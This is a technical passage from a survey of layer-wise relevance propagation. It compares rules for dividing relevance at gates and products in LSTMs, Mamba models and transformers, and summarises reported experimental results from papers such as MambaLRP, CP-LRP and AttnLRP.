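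Networks without normalization layers can also need more than one rule. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) applied LRP to NFNets, a family of image networks designed to work without normalization layers. The researchers knew of no LRP package that supported NFNets, so they sorted the networks' layer patterns into cases and defined a rule for each.

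## Gates in recurrent networks and state-space models

After training, batch normalization and skip connections are weighted sums, but a gate multiplies two activations that both depend on the input. The gate value $g$, usually between 0 and 1, sets how much of the signal $s$ passes, so the output is $p = g\,s$.

The rules for weighted sums need a contribution from each input, and these contributions must add up to the output. In the sum 3 + 1, the contributions are 3 and 1. In the product 0.5 × 4 = 2, no part of the 2 belongs to one factor alone, so the generic formula has no contributions to use in its numerator. Setting either factor to zero removes the whole output, so crediting each factor with the change its removal causes gives a total of 4. The usual fallback, gradient × input, also doubles the relevance, because each factor times its derivative is 2.

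### Three ways to divide a product

Researchers have mostly used three rules for a product with relevance $R_p$. The first gives everything to the signal:

$$R_g = 0, \qquad R_s = R_p.$$

An equal split ignores the values of the two factors:

$$R_g = R_s = \tfrac{1}{2} R_p.$$

A proportional split copies the rule for sums:

$$R_g = \frac{g}{g + s}\,R_p, \qquad R_s = \frac{s}{g + s}\,R_p.$$

A variant of the proportional split uses absolute values. The table lists the gate's and the signal's shares of the relevance when the relevance equals their product.

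| Rule | 0.5 × 4 | 0.5 × (−4) | 1 × 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to the signal | (0, 2) | (0, −2) | (0, 2) |
| Equal | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (1, 1) |
| Proportional | (0.22, 1.78) | (0.29, −2.29) | (0.67, 1.33) |
| Proportional, absolute | (0.22, 1.78) | (−0.22, −1.78) | (0.67, 1.33) |

The proportional split is hard to defend because it compares the sizes of two numbers that the network never adds. The shares therefore differ between the first and last columns, even though the product is the same. The denominator is also zero when the signal equals the negative of the gate.

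Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) introduced the all-to-signal rule in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*. They argue that the gate has already had its effect in the forward pass, because a nearly closed gate makes the product small, and a small product receives little relevance from the layer above. *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (2020) expresses the same idea by treating the gate as a fixed operator, which makes the product linear in the signal.

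*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019) adds a justification from deep Taylor decomposition. Typically the gate is the output of a sigmoid function and the signal is the output of a hyperbolic tangent (tanh). A sigmoid is never zero, so the product of gate and signal can be zero only where the signal is zero. The nearest root point therefore leaves the gate unchanged, and the gate's term in the expansion disappears. The expansion is exact if the signal has no tanh, but can be far off if it does. For a signal of tanh(2), about 0.96, the first-order term is 2. The argument also works only if the signal can reach zero, which matters in one of the experiments below.

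### Tests on LSTM networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence step by step and carries a state forward. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) does this with a memory cell $c_t$ and three gates, for input ($i_t$), forgetting ($f_t$) and output ($o_t$). At each step it computes the gates and a candidate value $z_t$ from the current input and its own previous output, and then

$$c_t = i_t z_t + f_t c_{t-1}, \qquad y_t = o_t \tanh(c_t).$$

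LRP treats the sequence as a deep network with one layer per step, using LRP-ε for the sums and one of the rules above for the products. The gates influence where relevance goes even if they receive none. Under the all-to-signal rule, the relevance of something stored 20 steps ago is multiplied by the product of the forget gates since then. If each gate is 0.9, about 12 percent is left.

Arras, Montavon and colleagues tested their rule on an LSTM that sorts film reviews into five classes from very negative to very positive. They compared it only with the squared gradient, not with other product rules. For the class "very positive", the words with the highest gradient scores included "broken-down" and "lackadaisical", while LRP ranked "funnier", "charm" and "polished" near the top. Deleting words in order of LRP relevance also changed the network's accuracy more than deleting them in order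 of gradient score. The network classified only 46.3 percent of full sentences correctly, so some odd explanations may reflect its mistakes.

In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019), Arras, Osman and colleagues compared the product rules on the same network. They removed up to three words from each of 1,849 sentences, starting with the words that most supported the correct class if the network had classified the sentence correctly, or those that most opposed the correct class if it had not. They scaled the change in accuracy so that random removal scores 0 and the most effective method scores 100. That method measures how blanking out each word changes the class probability.

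They also designed an arithmetic task for which the correct relevance is known. Each sequence contains random numbers, two of which are in a separate row of the input. The network must output the sum of these two numbers or, in a second version, their difference. The function is linear, so the relevance of each of the two numbers should be proportional to its value, with the sign reversed for the number being subtracted, and the other numbers should have none. An LSTM with a single memory cell and 17 trainable parameters can solve either version. The researchers trained 50 such networks per version on sequences of 4 to 10 steps and computed attributions for 2,500 sequences of 13 or 14 steps.

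The last two columns below give the correlation between relevance and value for the first and the second number. The ideal results are (1, 1) for addition and (1, −1) for subtraction.

| Method | Removing supporting words | Removing opposing words | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to the signal | 97 | 49 | (1.00, 1.00) | (0.99, −0.99) |
| Equal | −3 | 3 | (0.29, 0.51) | (0.08, −0.29) |
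| Proportional | 15 | 11 | (0.01, 0.10) | (0.03, −0.08) |
| Proportional, absolute | −1 | −1 | (0.07, 0.12) | (0.01, −0.23) |
| Gradient × input | 66 | 31 | (1.00, 1.00) | (0.98, −0.99) |
| Removing one input at a time | 96 | 50 | (1.00, 1.00) | (0.99, −0.69) |

The all-to-signal rule performed best by a wide margin. In both arithmetic tasks it placed over 99 percent of the absolute relevance on the two numbers that mattered, compared with 54 and 42 percent for the equal split and less than 20 percent for the proportional rule. On the film reviews, using the equal split to choose which words to remove was no better than choosing them at random. Poerner, Schütze and Roth (2018) also gave gates no relevance in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement*. LRP was one of the two best methods in their test of finding the subject that determines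 a verb's form.

The arithmetic task suits the all-to-signal rule, though. With one memory cell, the gates mainly have to separate the two important numbers from the rest, so relevance sent to a gate is likely to end up on inputs that should have none. When Arras and colleagues added memory cells, the rule's results got worse. They suspect that the larger networks also used their gates to store the numbers.

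### When the gate carries the evidence

The same chapter describes a task in which ignoring the gate gives the wrong answer. An agent moves left or right along a line and collects coins, but the coins count only after it has picked up a moneybag. It receives its whole reward at the end. The researchers trained an LSTM to predict the reward from the sequence of events and used LRP to trace the prediction back to those events.

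The network had learned to store the moneybag event and use it to open the input gate of a coin counter. The all-to-signal rule therefore gave the moneybag no relevance, although the coins would have been worthless without it. The equal and proportional splits both gave it relevance. The evidence is heatmaps for individual sequences, but the error is clear because the rules of the game are known.

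This LSTM was also modified to have no forget or output gates and to compute its candidate value with a sigmoid instead of a tanh. A sigmoid signal cannot be zero, so the root-point argument for the all-to-signal rule no longer holds. The best product rule therefore varied within one family of networks, depending on whether a gate only filtered the evidence or contained some of it. This supports the claim that the choice of rule depends on the model, since the layer type alone would not have shown which rule was best.

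### Mamba and MambaLRP

State-space models also carry a state along a sequence, but with a simpler update than an LSTM's. In Mamba, the best-known model of this kind, the central step is

$$h_t = \bar{A}_t h_{t-1} + \bar{B}_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t.$$

The factor $\bar{A}_t$ sets how much of the old state $h_{t-1}$ to keep, $\bar{B}_t$ how much of the input $x_t$ to add, and $C_t$ how to read out the result. Mamba computes all three from the input, so it can keep some items and discard others. Each block then multiplies the readout by another gate. Mamba's running time grows in proportion to the sequence length, while a standard transformer's grows with the square of the length.

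In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) started from gradient × input and found three places where the total relevance changed.

The SiLU activation function, $x\,\sigma(x)$, multiplies a number by its own sigmoid. At $x = 2$ its output is 1.76, but gradient × input gives 2.18 because the gradient also includes the change in the sigmoid. MambaLRP holds the sigmoid constant, so the relevance passes through unchanged. The relevance doesn't need to be divided between the two factors because both come from the same neuron.

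In the state update, the input acts both directly and through $\bar{A}_t$, $\bar{B}_t$ and $C_t$, and gradient × input counts both routes. MambaLRP holds these parameters constant. The update is then an ordinary weighted sum, and LRP-0 applies. With one-dimensional states, the input receives

$$R_{x_t} = \frac{\bar{B}_t x_t}{\bar{A}_t h_{t-1} + \bar{B}_t x_t}\,R_{h_t}.$$

This is the all-to-signal rule, with the parameters as gates.

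At the output gate, gradient × input doubles the relevance, as in the 0.5 × 4 example. MambaLRP instead splits the relevance equally between the gate and the signal. In code, it treats half of the product as a constant and then computes gradient × input as usual. A single Mamba block therefore uses both product rules.

The researchers tested the method on three sizes of Mamba language model and on Vision Mamba, which processes images as sequences of patches. They removed words or pixels in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least. Their measure is the area under the score curve for least-relevant-first removal minus the area for most-relevant-first removal, and higher values are better.

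| Method | Film reviews, largest model | Medical biographies, largest model | ImageNet, Vision Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | −0.043 | −1.434 | −0.018 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.322 | 1.937 | 1.217 |
| Attention-based method for Mamba | 0.341 | 5.326 | 2.676 |
| LRP without the three repairs | 0.820 | 5.305 | 2.548 |
| MambaLRP | 1.157 | 7.083 | 4.715 |

Leaving out one repair at a time showed which of them mattered. These scores are for the film reviews, with the smallest language model, and for ImageNet:

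| Version | Film reviews | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| All three repairs | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| No repair for SiLU | 1.943 | 4.618 |
| No repair for the output gate | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| Output gate held constant (all to the signal) | 1.577 | 3.592 |
| No repair for the state update | 0.577 | 0.144 |

For the output gate, the equal split beats the all-to-signal rule, which is the reverse of the result for LSTMs. The all-to-signal rule also scores below the version with no repair, which doubles the relevance at every gate but gives both factors the same amount. Giving one factor no relevance therefore did more harm at this gate than breaking conservation. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues suggest that the equal split better preserves the direction of the gradient.

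Once the products had their own rules, mixing rules in the other layers made little difference. On Vision Mamba, LRP-0 in all the linear and convolutional layers scored 4.684. Using LRP-γ in the convolutions alone raised the score to 4.715, while using it in all of these layers lowered the score to 4.196. LRP-γ brought no noticeable gain on the language models. For this architecture, the results support special product rules much more strongly than a composite.

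### Later tests of Mamba explanations

Pitorro and Treviso (2025), in *LaTIM*, had Mamba copy a sequence, so each copied item should depend on its original. MambaLRP identified these pairs poorly. The area under its detection curve was 0.40, compared with 0.88 for the best version of their own method, LaTIM, and about 0.5 for random guessing. MambaLRP's success in removal tests therefore doesn't guarantee that it can trace individual connections. LaTIM divides each output among the earlier items while treating the output gate as a fixed factor, which amounts to the all-to-signal rule. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the product rule may not be the cause of MambaLRP's low score.

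VMamba, another image model, scans the picture in four directions. Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, explain the difference between its score for an image and its score for a reference image. For a product with reference values $g_0$ and $s_0$, and changes $\Delta g$ and $\Delta s$ from them, they use

$$R_g = s_0\,\Delta g + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta g\,\Delta s, \qquad R_s = g_0\,\Delta s + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta g\,\Delta s.$$

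This is the Shapley value for two factors. If both reference values are zero, it reduces to the equal split. If the reference leaves the gate unchanged and sets only the signal to zero, then $\Delta g = 0$ and the signal receives all the relevance. The two main product rules are therefore the same formula with different references. The choice between them depends on whether the gate would also have been zero without the evidence.

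VMamba's state update includes a product of three factors. If relevance is split equally in two steps, the result depends on how the factors are grouped. Grouping them as $(ab)c$ gives $c$ half the relevance and the others a quarter each, while $a(bc)$ gives half to $a$. Kakati and Puhan use the three-factor Shapley value, which gives each factor a third when all the reference values are zero.

One comparison of MambaLIFT and MambaLRP used 1,000 ImageNet images for each of two sizes of VMamba. When pixels were replaced with the average colour, MambaLIFT scored significantly higher on both sizes. When pixels were blurred instead, it was no worse on the smaller model and equivalent on the larger one. These versions of VMamba have no output gate, so the comparison cannot show how to treat one.

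MambaLRP also conserved relevance less well on VMamba. Its total typically missed the class score by 31 percent on the smaller model and 19 percent on the larger, partly because biases and normalization shifts, which cancel in MambaLIFT, absorbed relevance. But checking conservation doesn't catch every implementation error. When Kakati and Puhan deliberately put a wrong SiLU derivative into their code, the total stayed correct, and only a separate comparison with the gradient exposed the error.

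*Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) compared heatmaps with records of where people looked. MambaLRP's heatmaps for Vision Mamba agreed well with human gaze on medical images but diverged from it on natural images. The study used a different explanation method for each type of network, so this pattern could come from the method or the model. A heatmap can also be faithful to the model without matching human gaze.

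### The same rules in other gated networks

The squeeze-and-excitation gates in EfficientNet raise the same choice. Each gate averages every channel over the whole image, passes the averages through two small dense layers, and multiplies each channel by the resulting factor. The all-to-signal rule treats this factor as a fixed weight and leaves the relevance at each position where it is. An equal split sends half of the relevance back through the averages, which don't record position, so this half spreads over the image wherever the channels were active. The all-to-signal rule makes more sense for locating an object, but it leaves out the half needed to explain why the network amplified a channel.

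Rezaei Jafari and colleagues expect their rules to work for other recent models with multiplicative gates. Transformers also multiply activations, and *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* traces the two main ways of handling their attention weights back to the all-to-signal rule and the equal split for LSTMs. Products need their own rule, but researchers have used the same two rules for LSTMs, Mamba and transformers. A new gated architecture therefore mainly requires a decision about whether its gates count as evidence.

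## Attention, softmax and layer normalization in transformers

Transformers multiply activations in every block, so the two product rules from recurrent networks apply to them. They also contain a softmax and a normalization step that depends on the current input, neither of which is a weighted sum. Proposals for passing relevance through these two steps differ mainly on whether a token should receive credit for attracting attention or only for the information it passes on.

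### What a transformer block computes

A transformer represents its input as a sequence of tokens, such as pieces of words or patches of an image, with one vector for each. An attention layer lets the tokens exchange information. It multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. For token $j$, it compares the query $q_j$ with the key $k_i$ of every token $i$, turns the results into weights with a softmax, and adds up the values $v_i$ using these weights:

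$$u_{ji} = \frac{q_j \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad A_{ji} = \frac{e^{u_{ji}}}{\sum_l e^{u_{jl}}}, \qquad o_j = \sum_i A_{ji} v_i.$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the key vectors, and $u_{ji}$ are the softmax logits. For each token $j$, the attention weights $A_{ji}$ sum to one over $i$. A layer usually runs several of these attention heads in parallel.

A small feed-forward network then processes each token separately, and skip connections bypass both parts. Layer normalization standardizes each token's vector. RMSNorm, a simpler version, only divides the vector by its root mean square.

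The rules for weighted sums cover the query, key and value projections and the linear layers of the feed-forward network. They do not cover the product of query and key, the softmax, the product of attention weight and value, or the division in layer normalization.

### Where the total changes

One way to handle the product $A_{ji} v_i$ is to apply LRP-ε twice, first with the attention weights fixed, to divide the relevance of $o_j$ among the values, and then with the values fixed, to divide the same relevance among the attention weights. Each pass distributes all of the relevance, so the total doubles, as *AttnLRP* proves. An early adaptation of LRP, *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), avoided part of the problem by stopping propagation at the attention heads, since it needed only their relevance.

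Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, worked out what happens to the total under gradient × input. Let $x_i$ be the tokens that supply keys and values, $x'_j$ the tokens that supply queries, and $y_j$ the outputs of an attention head. If the logits and inputs average zero under the attention weights, then

$$\sum_i R(x_i) + \sum_j R(x'_j) = \sum_j R(y_j) + 2 \sum_j \mathrm{Cov}_j(u_j, x)^\top \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}.$$

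The last term contains the covariance between the logits and the token vectors. It is unlikely to be zero, because the head computes the logits from those same vectors. Some heads therefore receive too much weight in the explanation and others too little.

Layer normalization has a more drastic effect:

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]} \sum_i R(y_i).$$

The $\epsilon$ in this formula is a small constant inside the normalization layer and is unrelated to LRP-ε. With a variance of 1 and a typical $\epsilon$ of 0.000001, only about a millionth of the relevance is left, because doubling all the inputs leaves the normalized output practically unchanged. The gradient × input scores add up to the slope of the output as all the inputs are scaled together, so their sum is almost zero.

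If RMSNorm receives the inputs 3 and 4, their root mean square is about 3.54 and the outputs are 0.85 and 1.13. For the first output, gradient × input assigns a relevance of 0.54 to the first input and −0.54 to the second. The second is negative because a larger second input would increase the divisor and so reduce the first output. These values correctly describe the output's sensitivity, but they sum to zero, so they don't divide 0.85 between the inputs.

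### CP-LRP: holding the attention weights fixed

Ali and colleagues proposed treating both the attention weights and the divisor of the normalization as constants during the backward pass. Later papers call this conservative propagation, or CP-LRP. With fixed weights, attention becomes a weighted sum of the values, and the usual rule applies to each component $p$ of the value vectors:

$$R_{v_{ip}} = \sum_j \frac{A_{ji} v_{ip}}{\sum_l A_{jl} v_{lp}}\, R_{o_{jp}}.$$

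Holding the attention weights constant applies the all-to-signal rule for LSTMs, with the attention weight as the gate, so the queries and keys receive no relevance. Holding the divisor in the normalization layer constant leaves only the subtraction of the mean, which is also a weighted sum. A programmer can implement both changes by blocking gradients through the attention weights and the divisor, then computing gradient × input as usual. All the linear layers then follow LRP-0.

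The researchers tested each change separately on nine datasets with an insertion test, which adds the most relevant features first. Higher scores are better. Four of the datasets show the pattern:

| Held constant | IMDB reviews | SST-2 reviews | Emotions in tweets | Molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (gradient × input) | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.652 | 0.646 |
| Attention weights | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.675 | 0.645 |
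| Divisor of the normalization | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.702 |
| Both | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.750 | 0.707 |

Holding both the attention weights and the normalization constant gave the best score on all nine datasets, and most of the gain came from the normalization. Holding only the attention weights constant slightly lowered the score on two datasets. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that layer normalization needs its own rule, but weaker evidence that attention does.

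### AttnLRP: giving relevance to queries and keys

CP-LRP cannot show why a head attended to one token rather than another, because no relevance reaches the queries and keys. Achtibat and colleagues addressed this in *AttnLRP* by splitting each product equally, so that attention weights and values each receive half of the relevance:

$$R_{A_{ji}} = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji} v_{ip}}{2\,o_{jp}}\, R_{o_{jp}}, \qquad R_{v_{ip}} = \sum_j \frac{A_{ji} v_{ip}}{2\,o_{jp}}\, R_{o_{jp}}.$$

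In practice, a small ε stabilizes the denominators. The half that goes to the attention weights must then pass through the softmax. A first-order Taylor expansion at the actual logits gives the rule

$$R_{u_{ji}} = u_{ji} \Big( R_{A_{ji}} - A_{ji} \sum_l R_{A_{jl}} \Big).$$

Finally, each logit's relevance is shared equally between query and key, again in proportion to their contributions.

An attention head with two tokens shows the difference between the methods. Its logits are 1.10 (ln 3) and 0, so the attention weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The tokens have scalar values 1 and 5, so the output is 0.75 · 1 + 0.25 · 5 = 2, and we set its relevance to 2.

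| Method | Value 1 | Value 2 | Logit 1 | Logit 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| AttnLRP | 0.375 | 0.625 | −0.41 | 0 | 0.59 |

The first logit receives negative relevance because it draws attention away from the larger value. If both logits were zero, the output would be 3. CP-LRP leaves this effect out, while AttnLRP includes it but does not conserve total relevance, since the attention weights had 1 unit of relevance and the logits received −0.41.

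Achtibat and colleagues attribute the missing 1.41 to a hidden bias. A softmax over $N$ logits of zero still outputs $1/N$ for each, much as a neuron with a bias produces an output without any input. They also tried two ways of enforcing conservation here, passing relevance through the softmax unchanged and distributing the bias's share equally over the logits. On one passage about Mount Everest, both gave relevances as large as 10¹⁵ in the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2, whereas those from AttnLRP and CP-LRP stayed between −4 and 4. Either way of enforcing conservation can assign relevance to a logit of zero, and the next LRP-ε step then divides by a number close to zero.

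The softmax rule's relevance scores also depend on an arbitrary choice of zero, as LRP-0's do at the pixels. Subtracting 1.10 from both logits leaves the attention weights unchanged but moves the relevance of −0.41 from the first logit to the second. This matters when interpreting the relevance of individual logits.

For layer normalization, AttnLRP keeps the rule from CP-LRP that each output passes its relevance to the matching input. It derives the rule by expanding around an input of zero, which removes the influence of the other inputs on the divisor. This justification is weak. With $\epsilon$ = 0.000001, the slope at zero is about 1,000, so the expansion greatly overestimates the output and needs a large bias to correct the error, which the derivation credits to the same input. The experiments by Ali and colleagues support the rule better.

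In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues prove that AttnLRP, too, is a modified gradient × input. The modification halves the gradient at each product, holds the normalization's divisor constant, and replaces each activation function with a constant factor. It leaves the softmax and the linear layers unchanged. This version ran about 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original software. The result also shows that LRP-0 or LRP-ε can serve every linear layer of a language model once the other operations have their own rules. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) extends this separation of rules by propagating relevance through the individual operations of the computation graph.

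### What the additional rules contribute

Achtibat and colleagues compared the methods on an image classifier and three language models. On the first three tasks below, the score is the difference between two removal curves, as in the MambaLRP tests. On the question-answering tasks, the score is the share of questions where the most relevant token was part of the answer.

| Method | ViT-B-16, ImageNet | Llama 2, film reviews | Llama 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, questions | Flan-T5, questions |
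|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| CP-LRP with LRP-ε | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| CP-LRP with LRP-γ | 6.06 | – | – | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

AttnLRP scored highest on every task, though an attention-based method that uses gradients matched it on Flan-T5. Its lead over CP-LRP was large on Llama 2 and Mixtral and small on Flan-T5. The three models contain different numbers of products. Flan-T5 has them only in its attention layers, whereas Llama 2 also has them in the gates of its feed-forward networks. Mixtral adds a router, which uses a softmax to set how much each of several feed-forward networks contributes.

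Replacing the rules one type of layer at a time confirmed that these products matter. On Llama 2 with film reviews, the new attention rules raised the score from 1.72 to 2.09, and the equal split in the gated feed-forward layers raised it to 2.50. On Mixtral, the score rose from 0.50 to 0.70 with the attention rules, to 0.78 with the gates and to 0.96 with the router, so more than half of AttnLRP's advantage on Mixtral came from the gates and router. CP-LRP's original paper did not discuss either, so the researchers extended its all-to-signal rule to them for the comparison.

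The question-answering test assumes that the model relies only on the answer tokens. The researchers acknowledge this is not entirely accurate, since a model may need other parts of the passage to find the answer.

### LRP-γ for images and LRP-ε for text

*AttnLRP* does use different rules for linear layers in the two kinds of transformer. It applies LRP-ε throughout language models, but uses LRP-γ in the convolutional and feed-forward layers of vision transformers. The LRP-γ formula given earlier enlarges positive weights, which suits non-negative inputs. Hidden values in a transformer can be negative, so a positive weight may make a negative contribution. The version in *AttnLRP* therefore enlarges contributions that have the same sign as the neuron's output. With $z_{jk} = a_j w_{jk}$ and $z_k$ for the neuron's output, it reads

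$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{z_{jk} + \gamma z_{jk}^+}{z_k + \gamma \sum_l z_{lk}^+}\, R_k & \text{if } z_k > 0, \\[2ex] \dfrac{z_{jk} + \gamma z_{jk}^-}{z_k + \gamma \sum_l z_{lk}^-}\, R_k & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The best composite for the vision transformers used γ = 0.25 in the convolution that turns the image into patches, γ = 0.05 in the feed-forward layers, and LRP-ε in the linear layers inside attention. The rule for the linear layers mattered far more than the treatment of attention:

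| Model | CP-LRP, LRP-ε | CP-LRP, LRP-γ | AttnLRP, LRP-γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 2.53 | 6.06 | 6.19 |
| ViT-L-16 | 4.96 | 6.97 | 7.17 |
| ViT-L-32 | 4.07 | 5.99 | 6.06 |

Achtibat and colleagues recommend skipping the softmax when propagating relevance through vision transformers if computing time matters, because little is lost. On Llama 2 and Mixtral, however, the rules for products and softmax brought most of the improvement.

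They used two settings because heatmaps from vision transformers were noisy, while attributions from language models were sparse and had no visible noise. They attribute the noise in vision transformers to shattered gradients. They suggest that text may be more robust because it consists of discrete symbols, but they did not test this.

The results are direct evidence that a setting suited to text can fail on images within one architecture family. The evidence that a setting suited to images can fail on text is weaker, because the researchers judged the noise in language models by eye and reported no scores for LRP-γ on them. Some noise may also have been hidden in the text results. For images, the researchers scored individual pixels, but for text they added up the relevance of all the components of a token's vector, and a sum over thousands of components can look smooth even if each component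 is noisy.

LRP-γ hardly helped on Vision Mamba, so image data alone does not explain the need for the rule either. *AttnLRP* cautions that γ needs tuning for each vision transformer and that the values it reports may not suit other models.

*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) extends the language setting to a third kind of data, the continuous inputs of forecasting transformers. It explains these models with LRP-ε in the gradient × input form and averages the absolute relevance of each input over many samples. If language models are protected from noise because their inputs are discrete, forecasting transformers should lack that protection. The paper cites efficiency and simplicity as its reasons for using LRP-ε, so its choice should not count as evidence that the rule is the best one for such data.

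### Relevance for positions

Attention by itself ignores the order of the tokens, so transformers add information about position. Some models add a position vector $P_i$ to each token's embedding $E_i$ at the input. Others, including Llama, use rotary encodings, which rotate each query and key by angles that depend on the token's position. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier methods lose the relevance that belongs to positional encodings. It redefines the input as pairs of tokens and positions, and assigns relevance to both the token and the position in each pair.

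For position vectors at the input, the ordinary rule for sums suffices:

$$R_{P_i} = \frac{P_i}{P_i + E_i + \varepsilon}\, R_{P_i + E_i}.$$

For rotary encodings, they treat the rotation as one factor of a product. In every layer, the rotation receives half of the rotated query's relevance and half of the rotated key's. This works only if relevance reaches the queries and keys, so it can extend AttnLRP but not CP-LRP. A token's final score is the sum of its positive relevance from the embedding and from its position in each layer.

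Whether earlier methods lost relevance depends on what counts as the input. Ali and colleagues used the sum of the embedding and position vectors as their input feature, so its relevance already included the position's share. The new rule separates that share. Treating position as a separate input is more debatable with rotary encodings, because the rotation for a given position is fixed and could just as well count as part of the layer's weights.

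The researchers compared their method with AttnLRP on three versions of Llama fine-tuned to classify film reviews. The error below is how much the model's output deviates from its original value while tokens are missing, so lower is better. "Adding" means filling an empty text with the most relevant tokens first, and "removing" means deleting the least relevant tokens first.

| Model and task | AttnLRP | Positions only | Both combined |
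|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, adding | 7.629 | 6.792 | 6.521 |
| Llama 2, removing | 6.548 | 6.823 | 6.325 |
| Compressed Llama 2, adding | 11.348 | 10.730 | 10.137 |
| Compressed Llama 2, removing | 10.067 | 10.774 | 9.685 |
| Tiny-Llama, adding | 8.065 | 3.918 | 4.915 |
| Tiny-Llama, removing | 4.030 | 3.947 | 4.082 |

The combined method had a lower error than AttnLRP in five of the six comparisons. Bakish and colleagues report a 51 percent improvement when adding tokens on Tiny-Llama, but this is for the version that uses only positions. The combined method's improvement was 39 percent.

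A further experiment shows that the gain depends on how the method adds up relevance at the end, so it is unclear how much comes from the new propagation rules. Without the step that keeps separate positive scores for each layer, the error on Llama 2 when removing tokens rose from 6.325 to 7.158, worse than AttnLRP's 6.548. Dropping the negative scores also breaks conservation in the final result, although restoring it was one of the method's aims.

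The results on images were also mixed. On three sizes of DeiT, a vision transformer, the method did better than AttnLRP in every test that removed the least relevant pixels first, but worse in three of the six tests that removed the most relevant first. Its heatmaps overlapped slightly better with the outlines of objects, at 51.4 percent on the base model compared with 50.1 percent for AttnLRP. The heatmaps of position relevance covered whole objects, while those from AttnLRP highlighted separate patches. Covering whole objects improves the score on a localization test even if the model relied on only a few patches. The researchers worked only on rules for positions and did not reconsider the other rules for attention.

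### Products that depend on brackets

You and colleagues show that AttnLRP's equal split depends on how a product is grouped, as it did for the three factors in VMamba's state update. Their example is the function $f = x_1 x_2 x_3$ at the point (2, 3, 4), where it equals 24:

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, $(x_1 x_2)\,x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Equal split, $x_1 (x_2 x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |
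| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 |

Leave-one-out gives the same result wherever the brackets are placed, but the relevances it assigns do not add up to the total. The three-factor Shapley value used for VMamba would give 8 to each input, so a rule for the whole product could avoid the problem.

Attention without a softmax can be computed in two orders, since $(QK^\top)V$ and $Q(K^\top V)$ are equal. The researchers trained such a network to 85 percent accuracy on small images of handwritten digits, then computed it in both orders with the same weights. AttnLRP's attributions for the two versions had a correlation of only 0.79 with each other, and their correlations with leave-one-out were 0.07 and −0.07. Integrated gradients gave identical attributions for both versions, but these had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out, so consistency between the versions did not ensure agreement with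 leave-one-out. In a standard transformer, the softmax between the two products prevents this reordering, so the experiment does not measure how serious the problem is there.

### Attention in different layers

In their second experiment, You and colleagues used BERT, a 12-layer language model, fine-tuned to classify film reviews from two datasets: SST, which contains single sentences, and IMDB, which contains whole reviews. They measured how well each attribution correlated with leave-one-out and ran a perturbation test that again compared the two orders of removal. Higher values are better in both tests.

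| Method | SST, correlation | SST, perturbation | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

On SST, CP-LRP agreed much better with leave-one-out, but AttnLRP scored slightly higher in the perturbation test. AttnLRP's advantage came from finding the words whose removal hurt the prediction most. CP-LRP was better at the other part of the test, which was finding words that the model could do without. On IMDB, the two methods' correlations with leave-one-out were almost equal, and CP-LRP had the higher perturbation score.

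Leave-one-out scored lower than both LRP methods in the perturbation test, and by a wide margin on IMDB. In a long review, many words may support the same verdict, so removing one changes little. A high correlation with leave-one-out is therefore a questionable goal for long texts.

You et al. identify two ways the softmax rule can go wrong. When all the logits are equal, attention is even by default and reflects no evidence from any token, but the rule may still distribute relevance for it. When the logits are large but similar, removing one token can change the attention weights too much for a first-order expansion to capture. However, CP-LRP skips both the softmax rule and the equal split, so comparing it with AttnLRP cannot show which of the two caused the lower correlation.

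They then held attention fixed, as in CP-LRP, in only some of the layers. A selection of the results shows how much the best choice depends on the test:

| Layers with fixed attention | SST, correlation | SST, perturbation | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| 1 to 6 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 6.37 |
| 1 to 9 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 6.41 |
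| 11 and 12 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 6.67 |
| 7 to 12 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 6.73 |
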